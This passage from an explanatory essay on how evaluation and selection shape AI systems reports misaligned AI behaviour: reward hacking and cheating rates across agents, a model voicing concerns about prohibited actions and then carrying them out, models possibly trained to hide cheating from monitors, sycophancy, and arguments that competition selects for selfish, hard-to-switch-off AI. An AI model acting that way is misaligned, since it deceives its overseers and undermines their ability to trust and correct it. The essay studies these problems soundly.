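A generation is a poor guide to how long the comparison has to take because, as Turing pointed out in 1950, survival is a slow test and an experimenter can judge sooner. Cotra herself listed several ways to avoid long tests. Human raters could reward AI systems for behaviour long before its benefit arrives, as adults do when they reward children for brushing their teeth. Some skills, such as the rules of arithmetic, carry over from small problems to large ones. Long-range behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat people at matches of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about 2 minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.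 But if even 1% of the data points had to last a year, the average would be at least 3.7 days, however short the rest were.

Cotra chose 2050 as her median date for transformative AI, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Better methods made computation about three times as effective each year, instead of about 1.3 times. With hardware and spending included, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, while her model implied 3.6-fold. At those rates, effective computation would be a thousand times higher than forecast after a little over six years, which is the difference between one row of the table and the next.

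That error makes it hard to tell from timing which horizon was right. Cotra's horizon measures how long training must wait for feedback, while the time horizons published by the evaluation organisation METR measure the length of tasks a model can complete. A model that learned from quick feedback might still complete long tasks. Astral Codex Ten relies on task length, rather than feedback time, when it rules out the short horizon on the grounds that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds.

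Models seem to have learned to do long tasks from training that consisted mostly of short ones. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that training was perhaps 90% next-token prediction and 9% simple coding problems and short essays, yet models were completing longer and longer tasks. Human writing probably explains a good part of this. A comment in *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* describes an imagined AI chief executive that runs a company by email, imitating great executives of the past, but cannot fetch a visitor a coffee. A model can learn from those executives' emails one token at a time, even though the executives needed whole careers to learn what worked.

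### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning on long tasks loses that advantage, because the model may get feedback only at the end, on whether it succeeded. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated how much this matters in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

In pre-training, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing which token comes next. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits once the model predicts text fairly well. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, however long the attempt, and reaches that maximum only if the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of q, the information is −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q), which gives 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 at 99%.

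Ord took 10,000 tokens as the length of a typical attempt at a hard reasoning problem, and a million as a reasonable guess for a software task at the limit of 2025 models. Pre-training on the same numbers of tokens would offer about 30,000 and 3 million bits, respectively. Even the person choosing one picture out of 16 in Takagi's breeding programs supplied 4 bits per choice. In a companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation when a model is used takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

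These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn. Ord acknowledged that much of the information in pre-training is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas information about whether a model succeeded at a task is nearly always useful. He expected the drawback to be narrowness, with models improving greatly at what developers train them on and less at everything else.

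Developers can also get more information from each attempt. One way, suggested by Ord, is to give credit for partial success. Checking 100 steps of a million-token task raises the maximum from 1 bit to 100, still 30,000 times less than pre-training, and it works only if something can judge the steps. Another way is to replace tasks that the model almost always fails. A task that it passes once in a thousand attempts yields about 0.011 bits per attempt, and one that it passes half the time yields almost 90 times as much.

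Strong pre-training makes the biggest difference, because a model that already has a skill needs very little information to start using it. Picking one of a million approaches the model has already learned takes only about 20 bits. That fits the earlier finding that 30 random variants per round can improve a trained model with billions of parameters.

Epoch AI replied to Ord that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that its efficiency has probably improved a great deal since OpenAI's first reasoning models. It agreed that letting a model think for longer is often cheaper when that works, but pointed out that reinforcement learning also enables a model to solve tasks it could not have solved before, however long it thought.

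Ord's ratio also doesn't imply that progress must slow down. A fixed handicap, even of 10,000, makes every gain harder, but it doesn't make each gain harder than the last. For progress to slow, the handicap would have to grow, as it would if attempts kept getting longer and still yielded only a single bit. The results have not shown a slowdown so far. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, found that the length of tasks models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, though it predicted a slowdown once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets.

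The evolution strategies described earlier may also suit long attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to spread credit for a result over every turn, and each turn adds noise to the estimate. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) avoids this build-up of noise by changing the model's parameters once and scoring the whole attempt. The final score is still harder to learn from as tasks get longer.

### How small errors add up

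A model can get better at long tasks without anyone scoring one, simply by making fewer mistakes per step. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the length it can manage:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of one half, a model with a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 can complete a task of 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 can complete 693. The task length grows tenfold, but a short test would show only a rise from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like the end of progress. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and pointed out that task length can keep doubling while step accuracy rises by less and less. Accuracy has to rise by half a percentage point to double the length from 69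 steps to about 138, and by only a quarter of a point to double it again.

A developer who compares the two models on 100 single steps can expect one mistake from the first and probably none from the second, which is hardly enough to choose between them. On a 200-step task, the first succeeds 13% of the time and the second 82%. Thousands of short questions would also separate them, but less efficiently.

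The formula also predicts that task lengths at 50% and 80% success rates grow in proportion, since changing s only multiplies n by a constant. The talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* notes that the two growth rates are nearly equal in METR's data. But other models could produce the same pattern, and a direct test contradicted the assumption that every step is equally reliable.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

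The models became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no wrong answers in the record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more errors they planted, the further accuracy fell. Larger models lost less accuracy because of length, but not because of errors. One explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which is another mistake when the text is already full of them.

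Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Rewarding whole attempts may have weakened a tendency that came from scoring one token at a time. But these models also worked without their earlier reasoning in context, and removing old turns from the context helped ordinary models too, so the experiment can't separate the effects of training and context.

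Reasoning also let models do longer tasks in one go. Without reasoning first, none of the large models could add up more than six words at once with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the formula, GPT-5's result means about one error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, and the task is very artificial. Real work offers many possible actions at each point, and people can often notice and undo a mistake, which the formula rules out.

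### Training on short tasks, performing on long ones

Solving a chain of problems takes more than accuracy on each step, so training on single steps may not be enough. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested this by chaining school arithmetic problems so that each answer fed into the next question. Their model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but it solved 35.1%. Reinforcement learning on single problems raised that to 39.4%, while training that later included chains of two raised it to 56.2%. The model had apparently lacked a separate skill, keeping track of intermediate results, that single problems did not require.

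Training only on the longest chains did not work either. The model solved 3.6% of five-step chains at the start, so if it made eight attempts at a time, all eight would fail in about three cases out of four, and their scores would not separate good attempts from bad. Lengthening the chains in stages worked best, raising the five-step score to 9.8%. *KLong* (2026) used a similar approach for much longer work, splitting long runs into pieces and then extending the time limit in stages.

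Experiments have produced mixed results on how well agents trained on short tasks handle longer ones. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 study of Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, found that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones with no further training. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model trained on four-step tasks completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks.

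The kind of task probably explains some of the difference. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, skill can extend from short tasks to long ones if the system acts the same way whether its target is the final goal or a waypoint on the best route there. A walker with a good map can act this way. The sixteen-step tasks were more like assembling a report from documents that pile up at every step, where there is more to keep track of as the job goes on.

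The length of training runs also affects a model's habits, and can change how persistent it is without anyone choosing persistence as a criterion. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web-browsing agents limited to 5 steps learned quickly and then got worse with more training, while those allowed 20 learned slowly but did better on sites that required exploration. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained at four length settings. Agents trained at the shortest setting gave up too early, and those trained at the longest often kept fixing things that already worked. On one text-editing task, a model trained at the second-shortest setting succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while the one trained at the longest succeeded in 3 of 8 and its runs were almost twice as long. Eight attempts are too few to be strong evidence, but the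 same pattern appeared across the wider set of tasks.

### Qualities that show up late

Reliability and bookkeeping affect the result of a somewhat longer test, but some other qualities don't affect the result of any test a developer can finish before deciding what to keep.

Short tests that score only whether a program works today do not select for maintainable code, which another engineer can safely change next year. If maintainable code takes extra effort to write, selecting for quick success even selects against it, much as selecting chickens for weight weakened their legs. Developers can partly test for maintainability, for instance by having a second model extend the program and scoring how well that goes, but this covers only the changes that someone thought to try.

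The evidence from 2026 on such qualities is indirect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI systems can complete software tasks about 20 times longer when success is easy to check than they can on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. Part of the gap may be because easily checked projects are also easy to divide into pieces. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on several measures since 2024, but warned that this may not hold for work that is harder to verify.

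METR's tests also cover only part of what long jobs involve. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report from February 2026. In a January note on the limits of these measurements, METR said that every task in its human-timed set is self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A model could do very well on such tasks and still be poor at asking colleagues the right questions during a long project.

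A developer can test part of a model's research judgement by asking it to choose experiments in a field where the answers are known, and can score the choices within hours. A decision to spend a year on one question rather than another is much harder to score, because nobody learns how the neglected question would have turned out. In July 2026 METR still described agents as ahead of people on small research budgets and behind on large ones, though its examples came from 2024 and 2025. It expected that people would eventually be unable to catch up on any budget.

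Harms that build up slowly are the hardest for short tests to detect, and larger tests don't help with them as they do with rare harms. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time, but a test of 50,000 will almost certainly find it. If a model gradually makes its users worse at their jobs over six months, a two-week test will miss it even with a million users. A developer that builds a new model every three months will have built two more before the first evidence appears, and may have trained both on conversations with the model that did the harm.

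## 2022 to 2026: selecting AI systems by human approval

A longer test helps only if the evaluator can tell good work from bad. For a chatbot's advice, summaries and letters, the evaluator is often a reward model, which is trained to stand in for human judges. Takagi anticipated such models in the survey.

### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI used a reward model to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

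1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. One ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned to predict which answer in each pair a contractor would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to raise its score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step.

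The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model assigns each a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's actual choice, much as in pre-training.

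The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs of answers. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors it had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70%. This signal was noisy, but training on it had a large enough effect that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

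### What an imperfect judge can gain

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves. The expected gain over an average answer is then:

gain = ρ × i × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between score and true quality, i is the selection intensity that breeders use, and σ is the standard deviation of true quality. This is the breeder's equation with ρ² in place of heritability.

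On these assumptions, a judge that picks the better of two random answers 72% of the time has a correlation of about 0.65 with quality. If σ is 10 points, the expected gains are:

| Answers to choose from | Perfect judge | Correlation 0.65 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.4 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 16.3 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 21.1 | 9.7 |

The judge with a correlation of 0.65 has to choose from 100 answers to gain what a perfect judge would gain from 12. Errors of this kind make selection less effective but never reverse it, so more candidates always help a little.

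### When more selection makes the result worse

Real reward models also have systematic errors, which can make selection harmful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a prompt with three possible answers. The model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The score is weighted 60% on quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

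Suppose only the third answer has that feature. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. That answer is rare, so score and quality still have a correlation of 0.82 across the model's ordinary output. Average quality is 0.74 for a single answer and 0.84 for the highest-scoring of four, but it falls to 0.81 for the highest-scoring of ten. It falls to 0.47 for the highest-scoring of 100, because a set of 100 answers includes the bad one 87% of the time.

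In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

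They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The gain in true quality, R, followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

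The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at 1.25 standard deviations above its starting level, when the best of about 1,400 answers is chosen. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000.

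Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. The size of the model under training mattered little, since one with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

These models are now old, but later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of training, with fresh comparisons and a retrained reward model in each. Overoptimization decreased but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains diminished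 after three rounds.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case where true quality meant accuracy on legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Quality need not decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks answers perfectly. Depending on the errors, quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

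The number of human comparisons also limits the gain. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in a simplified model that the gain is at most about σ√(2m), where m is the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their experimental results, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, closely fitted the predicted shape. Over that 500-fold increase, the square root of the logarithm rises by only 40%. Returns on additional human judgements therefore fall steeply, much as they do when a breeder tests more candidates.

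### Sycophancy

Human judges might introduce a systematic error by preferring sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them when they need correction. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three datasets of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries.

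Agreement is often appropriate, so cases where the user is wrong are more informative. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on who the judges are and what they think they are judging.

Training can in principle turn a weak human preference into a strong tendency in the model. When one of two answers in HH-RLHF was more agreeable, people chose it 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.35 in the reward model's score. If nothing else affects the score, ideal training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.35/λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A model that started out agreeing half the time would then agree 59% of the time with λ at 1, and 97% with λ at 0.1.

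Measurements of real models show a much smaller effect. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The models were already about as sycophantic after the earlier stage of learning to imitate example answers.

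This is good evidence against the common view that preference training is the main cause. Human approval could still have an indirect effect, because developers may take their example answers from models that have already gone through preference training. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers who measure sycophancy do not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

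Selection by users' approval failed publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

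Before the release, the new model did well in automatic tests and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when test results are good. Users who rated the answers they received had missed a fault that experts noticed after spending a long time with the model.

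### Selecting for votes

Chatbot Arena visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

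Choosing the highest of many scores also selects for luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

Two versions that actually differed scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that 38-point gap may be real, and a company that picks the higher scorer may well release a model that voters like more. It is harder to tell how far voters' preferences reflect general ability.

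Singh and colleagues tested this by training three versions of a model on different shares of Arena data. As the share increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-style questions, judged by an AI grader, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. A developer who looked only at the Arena-style results would have seen rapid progress that did not carry over to MMLU.

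### Whether human judgement caps capability

People cannot select for a difference that they cannot recognise. If research plans look equally good to every reader, readers' judgements have no correlation with the plans' quality, and choosing among more such plans brings no gain. Judges may also reward the appearance of success. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

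Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Few people can quickly find two factors of 8,051, but most can multiply 83 by 97 on paper to check that answer. If a judge can recognise improvements, as Dawkins did with his biomorphs, repeated selection can produce results far beyond what the judge could make.

Random mistakes do not impose a firm cap either, because combining many judgments can correct them. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. But a majority vote can amplify a shared mistake. If 60% of people prefer the wrong answer because it sounds more confident, a majority of 101 judges will choose it about 98% of the time.

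The cap is therefore high for tasks where people can easily see a fault once someone points it out, and low for tasks where checking the work takes as much effort as doing it. For instance, confirming that a large program has no security holes requires searching all of it. Reward models do not raise the cap by themselves, because they learn the mistakes that their human judges share.

People can still see large gains in many kinds of work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports figures from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, showing that the best AI agents did acceptable work on 2.5% of real freelance jobs in 2025 and on about a fifth a year later. But the agents still fail most of these jobs, so the figures are weak evidence of whether people could judge agents that were better than any freelancer.

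### Checks that need no human judge

Developers no longer need a person to judge each answer when a machine can check it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a model's attempts with automatic checks. Yang and colleagues describe it as an addition to the usual training stages, and IT Brew credits it with many of the recent gains in reasoning. AI graders extend automatic scoring to work that has no single right answer.

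| Evaluator | What it checks | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Whether the final answer matches a stored one | The problems and the stored answers |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the right outputs for certain inputs | The behaviour the program should have |
| Proof checker | Whether every step follows from the rules of logic | The statement to prove |
| AI grader | Whether the work meets a written list of criteria, called a rubric | The criteria and their weights |

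A proof checker can verify a proof that no person understands, so human judgement no longer limits which proofs can be checked for validity. The checker does not assess whether the theorem was worth proving. Unit tests leave more unchecked, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on other inputs.

AI graders are less exact, and the wording of their rubrics affects what they reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with graders whose rubrics either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher under the rubrics that emphasised these values. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can encourage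 sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

People still set the criterion when evaluators are automatic. OpenAI, for example, combines many reward signals for correctness, safety and users' approval, and the way it weights those signals shapes the resulting model.

### How often AI agents cheat

A model that earns rewards by passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work, like the evolved program that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list. Researchers call this reward hacking. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

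| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Such a wide range suggests that training on automatic checks need not lead to frequent cheating, and that developers' choices matter a great deal, though the test does not identify which ones. Even the lowest rate adds up, as Gray Swan warns in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. If each of 100 chances carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the probability would be 98%.

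The rates also depend on the test. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%. The next-lowest rate was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. Britain's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules of a test or goes beyond its permitted scope. Every frontier model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, according to The Decoder. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

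AISI used another language model to look for cheating in the records of these tests, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because that monitor may miss cases. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that developers may inadvertently train models to hide their cheating from monitors. If that happens, a low measured rate could reflect undetected cheating as well as honest behavior.

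Undetected cheating can also lead a developer to keep the wrong model. Suppose one model honestly solves 60% of a set of tasks, while another honestly solves 55% and passes another 10% by cheating. A developer who looks only at pass rates will keep the second model and build the next generation on it.

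## 2023 to 2026: are AI systems bred or competing in the wild?

A developer who keeps a model because of cheating they didn't detect has unintentionally selected for cheating. In 2023, Hendrycks argued that competition would make such selection far stronger. In his view, natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because companies and governments under pressure will hand decisions to AI systems and drop safeguards until people have little say in which traits survive. He also argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

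"Selfish" here describes behaviour and implies no intention. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so a gene for sparing all cubs would become rarer. Similarly, a company will find it harder to switch off an AI system that its daily operations depend on than one that does an isolated job. After a few years, more of the systems that companies depend on will still be running, whether or not anyone designed them to be hard to switch off.

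Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it should win more business. Oversight also weakens, because managers who check an agent's work closely at first stop after months without finding a mistake. Hendrycks thinks AI development already shows this trend. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they understand much less about the neural networks that came later.

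Having more options helps an agent only if using them brings an advantage. If a company loses its customers or its licence when its agent breaks the law, law-abiding agents may spread faster. Which traits spread therefore depends on what people reward and punish as well as on competition.

### Degrees of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions, which are broad enough to include dog breeding, but then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

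To separate breeding from unguided selection, they use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", which place evolving populations on several scales instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. In the central cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, variation is plentiful, and success depends on an individual's own traits. The fitness landscape is also fairly smooth, meaning a small change in design usually changes fitness only slightly. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply without varying.

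For Boudry and Friederich, the scale that matters most is how far intelligent agents direct the process. This table applies the main scales to four cases:

| | Natural selection | Dog breeding | AI model development | Self-copying software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Very accurate, with rare mutations | The same | Exact for a finished model, partial when developers reuse only code or data | Exact unless something alters the code |
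| Source of variation | Random mutation and mixing of genes | The same, but breeders choose the pairs | Mostly design, with some random search | None in most viruses, though some rewrite their own code |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Mostly small | From small adjustments to complete redesigns | Depends on what rewrites the code |
| Inheritance | Mainly from parents | From parents | From earlier models, rivals and published work | From the copied program |
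| What decides success | The environment | The breeder's wishes | Tests, developers and customers | Spreading and avoiding removal |
| Who controls copying | The organisms | The breeder | Developers, or anyone who has the parameters | The software |

Dog breeding differs from natural selection mainly in the last two rows, yet it has given dogs very different temperaments from wolves. Those two rows therefore matter most for predicting whether AI systems will be selfish.

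### What breeders and markets select for

Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, often by killing those that bit people or preventing them from breeding, but they have also bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich therefore distinguish domestication from safety. An army that selects AI systems for lethality controls their reproduction as fully as a company that selects them for politeness.

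Boudry and Friederich use control over reproduction as the test of domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates, and animals that escape human control altogether "go feral". An AI system would go feral if it copied itself without supervision. To evolve, it would also need a source of variation. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral systems could become dangerous and resist being switched off if they competed for computers and money over many generations.

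They think ordinary market competition is different, and compare AI with aviation. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers value safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that led to expensive settlements, which helped to bankrupt Pan Am.

The comparison with reactors and aircraft is weaker for harms that are hard to see. People notice a plane crash and know which airline was responsible, but an AI system that slowly damages its users' judgement may lose no customers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has many more uses than a reactor or an aircraft, and that its makers understand it less well. They reply that breeders knew nothing of DNA either. The breeders' ignorance did not make selection blind, although they sometimes got bad surprises, such as potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene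 became active again.

Another objection is that a clever AI system could pretend to be docile to survive selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the system is already selfish, which is what the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain. But Ofria's digital organisms evolved to hide their fast copying from a test, although they had no motives. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that selfishness could build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria noticed what his organisms were doing and changed the test, but they evolved another way to pass it.

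### Selection without a need to survive

Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) explains why selfishness may not be the default in AI systems. An animal's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, so its mental abilities evolved as part of a body that had to keep itself alive. Developers select models for performance on tasks, and switching a model off for a month doesn't change its score. A program that learns to win games, for example, gets no reward for playing more of them.

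Many AI products also have no single system that could survive as a unit, because they combine dozens of models that start up for one job and then stop. Copies of a model in different places can share what they learn through common updates, so the knowledge can remain after any particular copy is gone.

Drexler accepts that AI systems can act to preserve themselves. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to live and gain power, and can imitate them when the context suggests it. Drexler expects these learned patterns to be easier to change than an animal's drives. He argues that he needs only to show that some highly capable designs stay under control, whereas his opponents must show that none do. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that all capable AI must be dangerous, but a weaker one to Hendrycks, who accepts that safe designs may exist and predicts that other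 designs will outcompete them.

Drexler worries most about AI systems being selected to please people. Social media companies selected algorithms that held users' attention, and Drexler blames these for addiction and political division, even though they worked as intended. Sycophancy in chatbots is a milder example. More capable systems could become so good at giving people what they seem to want that those people lose some of their judgement and independence. Hendrycks also lists "appearing useful" among the traits likely to spread, so the two agree on this danger, though they disagree about survival drives.

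### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in a *PNAS* paper on "evolvable AI". The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines the term as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. In Tierra, a small ecosystem inside a computer, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites.

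Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect digital evolution to be faster than biological evolution. AI systems can inherit what earlier ones learned and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations, according to a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists other shortcuts from the researchers' article, including reused parameters, public code, merged models and adapters (small sets of added parameters that change a model's behaviour). The researchers compare this exchange to horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism, such as a bacterium, acquires genes from one that is not its parent.

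The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in essays, including Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a letter to *PNAS*. The fullest version is by Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes the article and answers it point by point:

| Müller, Steels and Szathmáry | Boudry |
|---|---|
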